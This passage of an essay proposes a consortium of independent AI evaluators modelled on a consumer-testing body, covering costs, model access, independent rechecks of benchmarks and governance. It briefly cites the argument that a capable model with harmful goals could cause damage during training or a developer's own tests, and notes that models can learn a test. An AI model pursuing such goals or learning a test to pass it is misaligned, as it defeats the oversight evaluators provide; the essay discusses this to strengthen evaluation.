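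Members could replace a quarter of the tasks each year for $75,000, or $9,375 per member. They could use the remaining tasks to compare old and new models, but only for a few years. ICRT's members face a similar choice when they improve a continuous test, although they don't have the added problem that AI models, unlike washing machines, can learn the test.

### Getting access to the models

An AI evaluator can test a publicly sold model through an ordinary account, much as a consumer organization buys a washing machine from a shop. It needs the developer's help only to test a model before release or with its safeguards relaxed.

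A consortium could negotiate this for all its members. Eight evaluators dealing separately with six developers need 48 agreements. Through one consortium they need only 14, one for each evaluator and each developer. Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, make a similar case for an intermediary, although they would admit developers as members. A developer might also find it more awkward to refuse eight evaluators than one.

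But a developer that disliked one member's report could cut off all eight at once. The consortium would be safer if its main test used only publicly sold models and treated early access as a bonus. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies act as brokers between evaluators and developers, or require developers to give certain evaluators access.

Testing only released models would miss some of the most serious risks. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluator Apollo Research, argues that a sufficiently capable model with harmful goals could do damage during training or the developer's own tests. A test of the released model could still inform customers and regulators, but it would come too late to prevent that harm.

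### When everyone makes the same mistake

If eight evaluators build separate tests, a mistake in one test misleads mainly that evaluator's readers, and the other seven results may expose it. In a joint test, all eight publish the same mistake, and readers who see the matching scores may take them as confirmation.

Mistakes are common enough to plan for. An agent could pass some TAU-bench tasks by doing nothing. According to Hugging Face, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's organizers found leaked data in one agent set-up for the same benchmark and removed it in December 2025. On two other benchmarks, they found errors in the test environment in about 40 per cent of runs.

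The members could pay two teams to build and run the whole test independently. Each member would then pay $100,000, which is less than a third of the cost of working alone but still a lot for a small evaluator.

A partial repeat would be much cheaper. A second team could rebuild a tenth of the tasks and their scoring for $30,000, and rerun the full test on five of the 20 models for $10,000. Together, the two steps would raise each member's bill from $57,500 to $62,500.

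How much the second team would catch depends on the kind of mistake. By checking ten of 100 tasks at random, it would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one faulty task if 20 were faulty, but only 42 per cent if five were. It would very likely notice a scoring error that affected every task, provided it wrote its own scoring program instead of using the first team's. It could also run an agent that takes no actions, a check that would cost almost nothing and would have exposed the problem in TAU-bench.

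Repeating a test cannot show whether the members chose the right thing to measure. If they all assumed that a dangerous hacker works alone, both teams could accurately measure solo hacking skill when teamwork matters more. So members would need to keep some money for their own tests, as ICRT's members do.

### What a consortium could look like

Two larger evaluators and six small ones could start with one continuous test of long software tasks, including attempts by human experts. These tasks suit sharing because they are expensive to build, software can grade many of them, and the results matter in every country. They also need no classified information, whereas Thurnherr and colleagues point out that some tests of biological and nuclear risks do, which makes those tests harder for private organizations to develop.

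The consortium would admit only evaluators that were independent of the companies they tested. Like ICRT, it would check applicants' accounts and sources of income, and it could require members to publish them. It would bar evaluators that took fees from a developer whose models the consortium tested, but allow free use of models if members disclosed it. Developers could provide access to their models and comment on the results without joining or voting. Each member would need someone who could run the software and interpret the scores.

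An AI consortium would need to change ICRT's cost rule, under which members pay only for the products whose results they publish. The consortium would spend most of its money before testing a single model, and if members paid only to run the models they wanted, nobody would pay the $300,000 to build the test. All members would share the cost of building and checking the test, and those that wanted a model's results would share the cost of testing that model. Each member's share would depend on a cost coefficient based on its annual budget.

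If the larger members had a coefficient of 4, the small ones had a coefficient of 1, and all of them wanted all 20 models, they would share costs of $380,000: $300,000 for building the test, $40,000 for running it and $40,000 for the partial repeat. The table also includes an assumed $15,000 per member for coordination.

| | Share of the test | Coordination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each larger member** | $108,571 | $15,000 | **$123,571** |
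| **Each small member** | $27,143 | $15,000 | **$42,143** |
| **Each small member, if a funder pays for building** | $5,714 | $15,000 | **$20,714** |

Each larger member would pay almost three times as much as a small one, but would still save money by including the small members. Without the six small members, the two larger ones would each pay $190,000 for the test instead of $108,571. Small members could cover part of their share by doing work, such as translating tasks or grading answers, credited at an agreed hourly rate. An evaluator that joined later would pay its full share of the building costs plus 10 per cent, so it would not save money by waiting.

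A change to the test programme would need the support of most members, and those supporters would together have to pay more than half the shared costs. The two larger members would pay 57 per cent but would still need three small members to agree. The six small members would need at least one larger member to agree. The small members alone would decide how to spend a tenth of the building budget, or $30,000, which is a right ICRT's small members don't have.

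A public institute, or a charity with no contracts from developers, would keep the secret tasks. Each task-writer would see only their own part of the test, and the second team would see only the tasks it was checking. The institute or charity would require developers not to keep the questions, and use a secure enclave wherever a developer offered one. For each result, it would record the exact version of the tasks, prompts, software and any AI judge, as *GUIGuard-Bench* recommends.

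Developers would have a week to point out errors in their results, much as manufacturers can object to ICRT's. Members would receive the results two weeks before the public, with separate scores for each type of task, so they could apply their own weighting and write their own reports. The consortium would then publish the overall scores for free, along with the model version, the date and the settings. It would not publish the first results until the second team had finished its check. If someone found a serious mistake later, every member would have to publish the correction.

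### Who would still be left out

A small member's bill of $42,143 would be 17 per cent of an annual budget of $250,000. It would be 42 per cent of a $100,000 budget, and still 21 per cent even if a funder paid for the building. Some university groups, including several in Africa, rely on computing credits from AI companies, which they could not use to pay dues. They could contribute translations, but would still need to pay staff to do the work.

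The independence rule would exclude evaluators that get their income from developers' contracts. This may affect more evaluators as the large AI companies hire outside auditors. The rule could be looser, but then a company's contractor would help design the test the company had to pass.

The main test would also be of little use to evaluators that specialize in unreleased models or classified subjects. Those with purely local questions would get some help from the $30,000 reserved for small members, but six evaluators could easily each want something different. An evaluator in Nairobi that wanted to know whether an AI model gives safe medical advice in Kiswahili might have to wait several years for its turn or find its own funder.
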